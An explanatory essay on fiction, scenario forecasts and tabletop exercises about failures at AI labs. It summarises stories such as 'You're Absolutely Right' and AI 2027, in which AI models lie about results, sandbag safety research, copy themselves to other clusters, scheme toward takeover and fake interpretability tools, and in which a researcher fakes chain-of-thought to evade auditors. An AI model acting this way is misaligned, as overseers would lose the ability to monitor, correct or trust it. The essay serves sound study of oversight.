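# Workplace fiction and scenario stories about failures at AI labs

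## What are stories about AI lab failures, and who uses them?

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that in October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that shuts down banking, internet access or even power and water.

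Stories about AI lab failures are invented accounts of things going wrong at a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models. For example, a model might escape from its test environment, or a researcher might hide an accident from the auditors. Some of the stories are short fiction, some are timelines of the next few years, and some are tabletop games in which players decide what to do. Their users include lab executives, government officials, researchers who study the risks of AI, and writers on internet forums.

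A failure mode, a term from engineering, is a specific way in which a system or organisation can go wrong. A threat model, a term from security, is a stated account of who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and what could stop it. Suppose a hospital keeps its drugs in a cabinet with an electronic lock. The lock springing open in a power cut is a failure mode. A threat model would also include a visitor who wants the drugs, an outage during visiting hours, the two minutes before the generator starts, and a nurse at the desk who would see the theft. A storyteller will readily include the visitor and the outage, but may be tempted to leave out the nurse because the story would be very short if someone prevented the theft.

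### Three forms and what their makers claim

Workplace fiction about AI labs consists of short stories set among a lab's staff that don't claim to be forecasts. *You're Absolutely Right*, published on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk, is one researcher's side of a chat log at an invented lab called Magma. The researcher wants a promotion and, over two weeks in August, builds a tool that hides a new model's reasoning from the people whose job is to check it. The author explained in the comments that the character reflects the view that intelligent people usually do terrible things because of local incentives and a habit of looking away, and only rarely because of a deep plan. *The Company Man*, another story from the same circle of readers, has a narrator who improves algorithms for a short-video platform and keeps up an ironic inner commentary to make the work bearable.

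Such writers claim psychological or organisational truth, so the passing of a date cannot refute them. They are wrong if people in those jobs, under those pressures, behave differently. A story can also get a character's motive right but mislead readers about what kind of person would act on it. In *You're Absolutely Right*, the researcher comes across as stupider than the author intended. The author regretted this, but had found it hard to write a cleverer character whose evasions readers could still see. A reader might conclude that only fools behave this way, which is nearly the opposite of the author's point.

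A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of the future, presented as plausible or likely. The best-known one about AI labs is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) says that scenario methods help decision-makers prepare for futures that are "plausible but not necessarily likely". A claim that an event is plausible is much weaker than a forecast that gives it a 90% chance by the end of 2027. A run of misses at that confidence would ruin a forecaster's reputation. To refute the weaker claim, a critic has to find a step that could not occur, such as an employee using access that no employee has. Problems arise when readers mistake a scenario offered as plausible for a prediction.

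In a tabletop exercise, players take roles and discuss how to respond to an unfolding crisis, while a facilitator decides what follows from their moves. Designers of these exercises claim to learn from them how people would decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the results of an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times. Players sat as a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and had to advise the President on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. Players who suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI favoured incompatible responses, so the players put great weight on quickly identifying the attacker.

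That finding is about decisions, and it came from the players. Many of them also said that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI, because the agents had already spread so far. The exercise is weaker evidence for this claim, because the designers had written the spread into the scenario and the players were partly repeating that premise. An exercise can also mislead if the players choose differently from the officials they stand in for, who would be tired, frightened and answerable for the outcome.

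### What the stories assume about labs

Nearly all these stories rely on a few facts about how labs work, including that a lab's staff use a new model before the public does. They have it write code, run experiments and help test other models, often with access to the company's own computers, when few outsiders know what it can do. In *You're Absolutely Right*, reports of the new model lying about results and deleting competing processes pile up only after the whole company starts using it. Lab executives seem to have a similar possibility in mind. Curi mentions that a catastrophe could come from a swarm of agents breaking out of an internal testing environment, or from an outsider misusing models that anyone can already get.

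Labs employ safety teams to look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in models. These teams can argue for delaying a launch, but the company that wants to launch pays their salaries. Outside auditors don't have this conflict of interest, but they mostly see what the lab chooses to show them. In the story, Magma deals with an outside firm that probes its models for weaknesses and a government programme that samples its work at random. The researcher easily gets round the programme by planning in an experimental chat tool they consider more relaxed.

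Much of what the fictional auditors look at is chain of thought, the written intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Suppose a lab asks a model to repair a program that fails a test. While reasoning about the fault, the model may write that deleting the test would be quicker than fixing the program. Someone who reads only the answer sees a program that passes, while someone who reads the chain of thought might catch the cheat. They could still miss it, since the written reasoning need not match the computation that produced the answer. Still, a tester in the story calls chain of thought "the only direct evidence of model intent we have." The researcher's tool replaces this evidence, using a second, smaller model that takes the question and the answer, writes tidy reasoning to connect them, and sends it to the auditors through the channel that used to carry the real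 chain of thought.

The researcher has a reason to hurry, because labs compete to release the best model and a few weeks' lead can bring customers and investment. At Magma, the manager credits the new tool with bringing a launch forward by as much as a week, and the researcher is thrilled. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about AI races. Players in charge of tech firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority inside the firm. This pattern shows what players expect of companies at least as much as what companies do.

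A lab has ordinary reasons to keep secrets, chiefly to stop rivals from copying its methods and thieves from stealing its models. The same secrecy can hide a cover-up, the deliberate concealment of an incident from colleagues, auditors, government or the public, and outsiders can find it hard to tell ordinary confidentiality from a cover-up. When Magma finally releases the researcher's logs, it removes every message the models wrote. It says this is a standard precaution against competitors who might train on them, which may be true.

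Confidentiality also helps explain why the stories exist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that people with only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on. A writer outside a lab who wants to think about its inner workings therefore has to invent some of them. Readers have trouble checking the result for the same reason.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

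People used stories for planning before AI labs existed. Herman Kahn, an American mathematician and political scientist, did military research at RAND from 1947 to 1959, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Kahn, Herman*. He described possible futures in stories, written as if by people living in those futures, and adopted the word "scenario" for them. The word spread through defence planning. A history of it by OpAnalytics cites a 1966 report on wargaming at the US Naval War College, whose author noticed "scenario" being used alongside, or in place of, the older term "general situation".

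According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, Kahn thought that nobody could predict the future, but that people could plan for it better with the right tools. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he considered a nuclear war that one side could win, and critics called this kind of analysis cold-blooded and too narrowly based. The second criticism applies to any scenario, because a planner can reason carefully from one step to the next even when the steps are poorly chosen.

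The oil company Shell took the method into business. Its planners sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, and soon afterwards Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor who had run planning at Shell's French company, joined them to get the executives to pay attention. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that ordinary forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s their errors grew more frequent and were occasionally enormous. Shell's planners saw that the price of oil would come to depend on the producing countries' political choices as well as on reserves and drilling, and that power could pass from buyers to sellers, as it did in 1973.

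Wack did not regard this as a prediction, successful or not. He wanted to change managers' mental models, the pictures of the world from which they reason, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) likewise describes scenarios as "coherent and credible stories" about different paths, which readers should not mistake for projections or preferences.

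Shell came through the oil crisis much better than its competitors, and the case made scenario planning famous, but it is thin evidence that the method works. Most of the support for scenario planning is anecdotal, and most of the anecdotes come from Shell, while companies that planned with scenarios and did badly have had little reason to write about it. Shell's scenarios also seem to have served as arguments, letting the company answer people who said that oil was running out by picturing a future market full of innovation. Scenario planning has gone less well at the US Defense Department, where it "has not fulfilled its promise", according to the Army War College's *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*. The paper quotes the analyst Paul Davis, who told Congress in 2016 that defence leaders had been badly served by analysis that suppresses uncertainty, which is the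 problem scenarios were supposed to fix.

People worried about AI took up the method in several ways. The LessWrong post *Scenario planning* introduced Kahn and Wack to the forum's readers and compared their approach with numerical forecasting. Intelligence Rising began as free-form role play in 2018. Government and industry followed in June 2024, when US officials, AI companies and security firms held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, which Axios covered in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

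In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) traces the history of the phrase "day after". It was the title of a 1983 television film, watched by 100 million Americans, about the aftermath of nuclear war. President Reagan saw the film before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had helped to change his views. In the early 1990s RAND used the phrase to name a planning method, and in 1996 it published a "day after" study in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson judges cyberattacks to have been the least effective of Iran's responses so far. This does not refute the study, which offered a scenario rather than a forecast, but anyone who took it as a guide to what Iran would do best was misled. The exercise about rogue AI agents belongs to a current RAND series that also has "day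 after" in its name.

### Specific worries or borrowed certainty

The argument for writing these stories is that it makes vague worries specific. AI Impacts, a research group, started collecting short invented histories of AI for that reason. According to its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the main purpose was to check that abstract views about the future, especially hypotheses about human extinction and proposals for staying safe, have a plausible concrete version. For example, someone writing a story in which a lab's safety team catches a dangerous model has to decide who on the team sees which log on which day, and whether that person can stop a launch. If nobody can write a believable version, that is a reason to doubt the general claim, whether it is comforting or alarming.

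A believable story shows that one path to the outcome is coherent, but not how many other paths lead elsewhere. The group's working method has the same gap. Participants write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, and revise until the criticism dies down. This tests the story against the commenters' sense of what is realistic, so any blind spot they share will remain in the story. The group also hoped to reduce bias by filling out the range of possible futures, but it said it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased selection.

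The opposing view is that stories make invented detail feel like knowledge. Lawson argues that the press treats a catastrophe scenario as evidence of the threat, and then treats the worry of important people as further evidence. Researchers call the underlying mistake "fictional evidence", which means treating invented events as observations of the world. Curi's reporting is close to what Lawson describes, since it relays that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months but includes little about their grounds for believing this. Lawson also suspects a sales pitch aimed at Congress. Curi does report that the planning centres on educating members of Congress and that companies hope to shape the laws that would follow a disaster.

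A scenario written with that kind of motive can still be true, but it is unwise to count a company's rehearsal as independent evidence that the disaster is coming. OpenAI told Curi that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worth doing. OpenAI and Lawson disagree about what a listener may infer from the exercise.

An experiment could test both views. If stories help people think more clearly, those who have written or read one should be able to name failure modes and missing safeguards they would otherwise have overlooked. If stories lead people to mistake invention for knowledge, their estimates of the danger should rise as the details accumulate, even though they have learned no new fact about any lab. Both effects could easily occur in the same person.

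## What do short stories about lab employees show?

Magma, the fictional lab in *You're Absolutely Right*, shares its name with an imaginary lab used by earlier writers on AI risk. It has many safeguards that could prevent a disaster, including outside testers from a firm called Phoebus, random government checks, and a rule that staff must report certain changes in behaviour and get fresh approval for them. The company's own chat assistant also objects to requests that look dishonest. The story is mostly about how one researcher, usually in a good mood, gets past all these safeguards in thirteen days.

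### Thirteen days at Magma

On 10 August, the researcher complains that Phoebus keeps taking screenshots of a new model's chain of thought, which contains random numbers, stray foreign words and long stretches unrelated to the answers. The answers look fine, and the model is doing well on its tests, including the safety tests. The researcher decides that the strange text means nothing, while Magma's leaders worry that the testers will take it to the press. From then on, the researcher treats the reasoning as a publicity problem and sets out with a manager to make it look better.

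The manager did something similar at the story's version of Facebook, where users wanted to know why they saw certain adverts and the company often didn't know. The manager's team trained a small model to write plausible reasons, which satisfied many users and became one of the biggest successes of the manager's career. A made-up reason for a gambling advert does a user very little harm, but at Magma a safety tester may decide from made-up reasoning that a model is safe to release. The researcher never mentions this difference, and seems mainly pleased to be reviving neglected research from the 2010s.

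On the first day, the chat assistant warns that the tool's description could mislead auditors, as could sending invented reasoning through the channel that carried the real reasoning. The researcher takes the assistant's suggested wording to the manager, who is not a native English speaker and apologises for the original. They change the wording but keep the channel, because changing it would inconvenience its existing users. Soon afterwards, the researcher has the original reasons for building the tool removed from its documentation, on the grounds that they would only confuse people.

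This may be the most useful step in the story for safety reviewers at real companies. If a reviewer asked whether anyone had raised concerns about the tool, the team could truthfully say yes and add that they had acted on the advice. The reviewer would also have to ask what the concern was and whether it still applied.

By 18 August, a third of the tests on the new model use the tool. The lead tester at Phoebus, who had insisted on seeing the real reasoning, now raves about the tool. Her enthusiasm is understandable, since tidy reasoning is easier to read and she has no original to compare it with. After a switch to a different underlying model, about 0.6% of test cases contain more aggressive language, and staff must report any change above 0.5%. The rule is meant to make someone re-examine the tool, but the researcher treats the threshold as a target to stay under and asks the assistant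 for a revision that will do better.

Three days later, the tool becomes official for staff and outside testers. The researcher, who had been depressed about failed experiments and two features that made little visible difference to users, now expects a promotion and hopes to look at houses with a girlfriend at the weekend. As far as a reader can tell, nobody at Magma has ordered any deception.

At 4:17 a.m. on 23 August, the researcher has a list of incidents. Besides lying and deleting other processes, Megalodon, the new model, has attacked suppliers' computer systems and tried to copy itself to a computing cluster called Manhattan. AI agents that test Magma's models have started to blame the new tool. The researcher asks the assistant to falsify the records, including backups, so that Megalodon will look like an over-eager helper. The assistant refuses and wants to report the request,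 but the researcher forbids it. The researcher spends almost two hours overriding the refusal, partly by turning up a setting named after Stanley Milgram, a psychologist who found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. Another automated check then blocks the work.

Shortly after noon, the researcher takes the problem to Megalodon, the model whose behaviour the false records would hide. It solves the problem in ten minutes and asks to use the researcher's login for the Manhattan cluster. The researcher isn't sure why it needs this, but agrees. A few minutes later, the researcher apologises to Megalodon and promises to upload files exactly as it instructs. The log ends with the researcher telling the model "You're absolutely right", a stock phrase of flattering chatbots that the researcher had tried to make the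 assistant say that morning.

The reader never sees the disaster, but in a note at the end, an auditor refers to a law on AI incidents with more than 5,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and mentions that the researcher has died by suicide. Magma publishes the messages of this one mid-level employee, with much of 23 August and all of 24 August missing, and too little about what anyone else at the company decided. It doesn't openly blame the researcher, but readers will naturally blame the only person they can see. The auditor points out that nobody can tell from these logs whether the researcher acted alone, but adds so many apologies and so much praise for Magma's transparency that the complaint would be easy to ignore.

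### Checking the story against a real lab

The story's plot depends on some general claims about labs that someone with access could check, though the story itself is not evidence that any lab has done what it describes.

One assumption in the story is that outside testers can't tell invented reasoning from real reasoning. Magma was already summarising its models' reasoning and removing personal data and trade secrets before outsiders saw it, so the new tool looked like a small extension of existing practice. A real lab could explain exactly how it changes the reasoning it gives testers. Researchers could also give experienced testers real and invented reasoning for the same answers, and see whether they can tell which is which and which they prefer. If they could easily spot the invented reasoning, the lead tester's change of mind would be hard to believe, and the tool would probably have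 lasted only a day or two.

The plot also depends on the lab rewarding people more reliably for popular tools and earlier launches than for finding problems. Promotion records and interviews with staff whose work had delayed a launch would help to settle whether real labs do this. The author based some of the character's voice on working in tech, drawing more on how the incentives there affected the author than on watching other people. This testimony is useful, but it comes from one person and concerns the tech industry in general.

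The easiest claim to check is that the assistant, which recognises the falsification and wants to report it, apparently needs permission from the person it is worried about. A lab could find out this week whether anyone except the employee who made a request is told when its internal assistant refuses. Automatic reports would produce some false alarms, and staff might dislike a tool that reports on them. Even so, a reader who had never considered this problem has learned of a failure mode and a safeguard that is fairly easy to add, which is what defenders of such stories hope for.

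The story is much vaguer about Megalodon. The researcher blames its behaviour on another team's careless training, and supposes that it tried to copy itself to get more computing power for its users' tasks. These guesses are weak evidence because the researcher wants an innocent explanation, and the story contains no others. How much difference the tool made is also unclear. The model's real reasoning was strange from the start, and by 23 August the researcher calls it unreadable. Auditors who had it might not have found a plan, but they would have found that nobody could follow it. That would have been a good argument for delaying the launch, though Magma's leaders might have gone ahead anyway.

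After the researcher agrees to upload the files, the story skips to the aftermath. A reader could reasonably guess how likely the tool, the promotion and the falsified records each were, given the events before them, but would have no basis for estimating the likelihood of the step from a company's computing cluster to thousands of deaths. The story can teach readers something about how a lab might overlook a dangerous model, but almost nothing about how much harm such a model could do.

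### A cleverer researcher

The author thinks that when capable people do terrible things, it is mostly because they respond to local incentives and don't look at what they are doing. This view comes partly from reading about corporate frauds and cults. The author's examples in the comments include FTX and Enron, which both collapsed in fraud; Unit 731, which carried out lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army; and normalisation of deviance at big tech companies, where people gradually accept warning signs because nothing bad has followed yet. As exceptions, the author names Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and Zhou Enlai, China's premier under Mao, who seemed clear-headed and simply had different loyalties.

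The author offered these as examples that came to mind, so they can't support a claim about what happens most often. Some don't fit well. Juries convicted the founder of FTX and a former chief executive of Enron of fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. The author could answer that people can deceive on purpose and still avoid thinking about who will get hurt. The researcher at 4:17 is a fair example, since they ask for forged records and say there is no need to cause colleagues any stress.

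One delighted reader compared the researcher to Burke, the company man in the film *Aliens*, but thought Burke was at least efficient. The reader saw the researcher as a stupid, lazy and cowardly liar whose only remaining skill was corporate language. The author was grateful for the praise but had wanted to write about a smart person.

The author blamed this difficulty on a lack of skill, but it may come from the form. Readers have to notice evasions that the character doesn't, and the simplest way to ensure this is to make the evasions clumsy. For example, the researcher avoids the government's monitoring and claims to be sparing its overworked staff. The excuse is funny, and hardly anyone would believe it. A real employee would give a reason that colleagues accept, and someone reading the employee's messages would probably accept it too.

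Nearly everything up to 21 August could still happen with a cleverer researcher. A sensible person might soften a tool's description, keep an old channel because people depend on it, and enjoy the compliments. The events of 23 August need someone who would forge records in a panic and then give a login to the model under suspicion. A cleverer researcher might hide the problem more quietly, or own up to the safety team that morning, in which case there might be no disaster. The ending isn't absurd, because frightened people do foolish things at four in the morning. But it depends on one person's character much more than the first eleven days do, so a lab that wanted to learn from the story would do better to study those days.

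### People who know the danger and carry on

*The Company Man*, which Tomás B. published on LessWrong on 17 September 2025, is about people who have considered the dangers of their work and carry on anyway. The narrator leaves the video platform to work on The Project, his company's attempt to train an AI that will train better AIs. He thinks it will almost certainly kill everyone, and he says so to the chief executive, Arden Vox. Vox isn't shocked. He once worried about this so much that he started The Project as a safety effort. Then he took ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew, in Peru, and concluded that there is only one mind in the universe and that a conscious machine will wake it up.

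Everyone the narrator gets to know on The Project has a private reason of this kind. He himself owns shares and thinks he may get a few galaxies if the machine happens to reward its makers. Krishna, the star mathematician, wants to build the most intelligent being that physics allows and marry her. Esther, a colleague the narrator is in love with, shares his fears. She believes that someone sane should be in the room when a crisis comes, and to get there she kept quiet about the harm that the video platform did to children. When the narrator tells her that nobody on The Project cares about safety and that she might do better at Google or Anthropic, she is delighted, because she can have more impact where she is. It is hard to imagine what she could learn about the lab that would make her leave, since she would take either care or recklessness as a reason to stay.

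The characters freely admit the danger in pairs, over drinks, a hookah or lunch, but never in a meeting where someone might have to act on it. One reader thought that the whole plot depends on nobody admitting the danger openly, which is nearly right. An investigator could look for this pattern at a real company by checking minutes and internal messages to see whether staff who tell their friends that the work may be catastrophic ever write the same thing to people who could stop it.

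About three months into a huge training run, the narrator sees in the morning's logs that the AI gave itself access to another team's computers six hours earlier. He has already written a script, as a present for Esther, that might shut down all the company's training clusters. She is reaching for the key when Vox orders her not to press it, and she stops. As she reaches for it again, the power goes out. She explains afterwards that she was used to doing what she was told.

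The scene may unsettle people who took a job to be there at the critical moment. It is weak evidence against their plan, though, because the narrator also tells Esther that the script wouldn't have worked. If he is right, her obedience made no difference. The company had already failed when it let a dozen people train such a system with no alarm for copies running on the wrong computers. No auditor, board or government appears in the story, and the only safeguard is a script that a paranoid employee wrote as a gift. To find out whether Esther's plan usually fails, researchers would have to follow people who joined labs for her reasons and see what they did when a launch worried them. Some may have quietly talked a manager out of something, and those cases would be hard to find.

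Linch (2026), in *Tomás Bjartur: The Last Prodigy*, finds that Tomás B.'s stories read like the work of someone deep inside the AI industry. No reports suggest that Tomás B. had an inside view of a lab. Linch describes a former web developer from a small town in a northern country who first visited California in 2025.

One reader had worked for a company they thought was helping to destroy the Earth, and remembered silently screaming while colleagues smiled and chatted about a music festival. Another knew at least two people involved in pushing AI development who, like Krishna, had made strange decisions in adolescence about how to arrange their own minds. A third found the characters too much like internet memes, but said they couldn't really judge because they didn't work in San Francisco.

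These comments are some evidence, but people who recognised their own workplace had more reason to write than people who recognised nothing. Readers like the third one are also unreliable judges, because if they learned about labs from the same websites as the writer, they will find the story realistic whether or not it is. Another reader compared the story to *Dr. Strangelove*, the film that mocked nuclear strategists at places like RAND, and would probably have sent it to former colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic if it had opened with a note calling it a caricature. Such a note would at least have warned outsiders to expect exaggeration.

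*You're Absolutely Right* is by an admirer of *The Company Man* who thought that its characters weren't really company men. They care obsessively about strange things and don't mind what or whom they break. The writer considers this a recognisable type in Silicon Valley, but probably not the most common one. That description fits Vox and Krishna very well but not Esther, who stops because her boss tells her to. It only half fits the narrator, who sometimes enjoys his work on the video platform because the goals are fairly clear and the results come quickly.

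Which type is more common matters because the two call for different safeguards. If most lab staff resemble Magma's researcher, a lab could do a lot by making it harder for them to avoid looking for problems. It could reward people for finding them, or send the assistant's objections to someone who doesn't want a promotion out of the project. Vox has already seen the evidence of danger and more of it wouldn't change his mind, so somebody outside the company would need the power to stop him. The two types also write differently. Magma's researcher sends cheerful updates about a popular new tool, while the staff of The Project joke about the end of the world. After a real incident, investigators could therefore learn a good deal about which type was involved from the tone of the internal messages.

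## How do scenario forecasts portray lab insiders, leaks and secrecy?

For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, took everything in it as given while he wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He was trying to avoid choosing the ending first and then inventing employees who would bring it about, as a short-story writer can. He pointed out that real events run from past to future, and that nobody arranges them to entertain a reader or win an argument.

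### One year at a time

Writing a scenario in chronological order, which forecasters call conditioning each year on the last, limits what an author can make happen later. If the entry for May says that a lab has no alarm for copies of a model running on the wrong computers, the author can't add one in June just to rescue the plot; someone at the lab must have had a reason to install it.

The weakness is that mistakes in one year's forecast carry into the years that follow. At several points in *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's next event seemed implausible to him, but he moved on because "I can't think of anything more plausible at the moment." He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his version, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce their own history from 2021, with as much detail and fewer errors. That challenge is a fair way to compare two forecasters,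 but it is less useful for deciding how far to trust one of them, because people can have good reasons to doubt a detailed history without being able to write a better one.

Kokotajlo wrote the piece for one of the workshops in AI Impacts' vignettes project, which he organised with Katja Grace. His invitation, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), said that participants needed neither literary merit nor realistic views about the future, and that they could come just to criticise. It gave two examples of useful criticism. The first was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The second asked an author whose twenty nations promise each other not to build AI agents to explain why and how they do so. Both questions are about what people and institutions would do, the part of a story that a writer interested in technology is most likely to handle carelessly.

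Kokotajlo shared the project's aim of testing abstract views by making them concrete. Having to ask what would really happen next also made him painfully aware of how little he knew. AI Impacts also hoped to notice themes that recur across many stories and might deserve wider study.

### Magma and the training game

A story can also make an argument easier to follow than it would be in the abstract. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra invented the original Magma, a fictional AI company, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). In her story, Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research, and AI systems eventually overthrow humanity.

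Magma gives Alex many kinds of task, scores the results partly through human judges, and trains it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If Alex writes a program with a hidden fault and the judge misses it, Alex scores better by reporting success than by admitting the fault. Training therefore favours appearing to perform well over actually doing so wherever Alex can predict the judges' mistakes. Cotra argues that a model clever enough to understand its own situation would learn to "play the training game", appearing safe and obedient at all times while deceiving people when that benefits it.

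This does limited harm in the lab, because staff can still shut Alex down. Later, Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on real research, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. Seizing control is then the best way for Alex to secure high scores, or almost anything else it might want. If Magma catches and penalises an early attempt, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra assumes that companies train the most powerful models they can without pausing, that this method of training keeps working as models grow, and that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover. She chose the assumptions about companies' behaviour because they made a good starting point, not because she believed them. She thought events were very unlikely to happen in exactly this form, but that a more realistic version would reach the same conclusion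 unless it changed one of the assumptions.

Cotra's Magma story has almost no characters. Nobody leaks a document or hides a test result, and she set aside the question of how people would respond to warning signs because it tends to take over the discussion. Her story can't be evidence that lab staff would ignore a warning, since she assumed that they take few precautions. Her argument depends on the link between scoring and deception, which a critic might dispute by arguing that judges would catch enough lies to make honesty the better policy. *You're Absolutely Right* later included the kind of character Cotra left out, an employee with reasons to ignore the warning.

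Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, kept Cotra's account of the danger and asked what Magma could do about it. He called his approach "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions as if the key events will happen soon, in a world much like today's. In the series' next piece, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Magma expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year, and has between six months and two years to set up special safety measures. The deadline is a disputable assumption about Magma's competitors, but it lets people who propose safety measures check whether Magma could use them in time, which it couldn't if a measure took five years to develop.

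### Who knows what at OpenBrain

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the others credit him with the fun parts. The team called the scenario's leading AI lab OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company.

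In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into other computers, copy itself to them and avoid detection if it escaped and wanted to survive on its own. The company decides not to release the model for now. This sounds responsible, but it also lets OpenBrain keep using the model for research. The only people who know its full abilities are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies who have been in the company for years. The spies steal the model in February.

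OpenBrain keeps the US executive branch informed, mostly because the government could stop the company and might find out anyway. It is less open with US allies. It has agreed to show its models to the UK government's AI testing institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only external release as deployment, so the institute hears nothing about models that are already doing much of OpenBrain's research. OpenBrain can withhold this information without lying or breaking the agreement. A government negotiating a similar agreement could prevent this by including internal use in the definition of deployment.

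In May, a defence contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance, a measure meant to keep out spies. Most employees get one quickly, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and "AI safety sympathizers" lose their roles or their jobs, the last group because the company fears they might become whistleblowers. One spy still gets through, and the government finds him or her in August, after it starts wiretapping employees.

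In *AI 2027*, most of the people who remain sincerely believe that the company takes safety concerns seriously and that its methods seem to work, and they think anyone who disagrees should prove it. By June, the best researchers are working in shifts around the clock to keep up with their AI systems, burning themselves out because they know their work will matter for only a few more months. A tired person who believes that might well be reluctant to spend one of those months on a safety review, though the scenario doesn't draw this connection.

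### The memo, the leak and the vote

By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, which the company could check only in narrow areas. Agent-4 has ended up wanting to continue its research and increase its influence. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

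The older Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's internal workings makes it better at some research on controlling AI. Noise should normally make a model's work worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing that research badly. Detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to.

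Each sign could have an innocent explanation. The detectors often give false alarms, and a model that does safety research has to think about takeover some of the time. The safety team has also shown, using models it deliberately trained to misbehave, that its methods could miss a scheming model. Agent-4 could therefore be scheming, but this doesn't show that it is. The most worried researchers put the evidence in an internal memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand it. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, their Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

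This is some way short of a cover-up, since the leaders hear the warning from staff whose job is to raise it and discuss it in a series of tense meetings. But the public has never heard of Agent-4, and nobody in the plot corrects the assurance OpenBrain gave the President a month earlier that its systems were fully obedient.

In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest. It sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage the project. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers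 a compromise of extra safety training and monitoring with hardly any delay.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not their cause, and the safety team's later memos join a "giant pile" that the company already ignores. Agent-5 ensures that the committee sees only reassuring evidence. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The researcher's tool at Magma had much the same effect, although a person built that one to please a manager. In 2030, a later AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

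In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read and check for lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, multiplying its expertise by five. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions' lies contradict each other, which finally persuades the leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in readable English, but speeds up research 20 times instead of 70.

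In the slowdown ending, the model's secrets come out, but the small group of executives and officials who now run the project keep many of their own. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world. Committee members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest. In March 2028, they agree to give both political parties equal access to the AI's help with campaigning, partly because they fear whistleblowers. The public still learns very little about who controls the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't offer this ending as a plan to follow. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), their group proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, with more transparency from labs and power spread across more companies and countries. In the slowdown ending, by contrast,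 the President shuts down the rival US projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

### Calculations and guesses about people

*AI 2027* comes with research supplements, which support some turns in this plot much better than others.

| Turn in the plot | Main support |
|---|---|
| A model outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 | A forecast from trends in the length of tasks that models can complete |
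| AI makes progress in algorithms about 50 times faster by September | Forecasts of computing power and of how AI speeds up AI research |
| Agent-4 wants something different from what its makers want | A supplement that compares hypotheses about AI goals, on which experts disagree |
| OpenBrain catches Agent-4 | Research on detection methods, and a guess about how hard a lab would look |
| Somebody leaks the memo | Judgement about people |
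| The committee votes 6–4 | Judgement about people |

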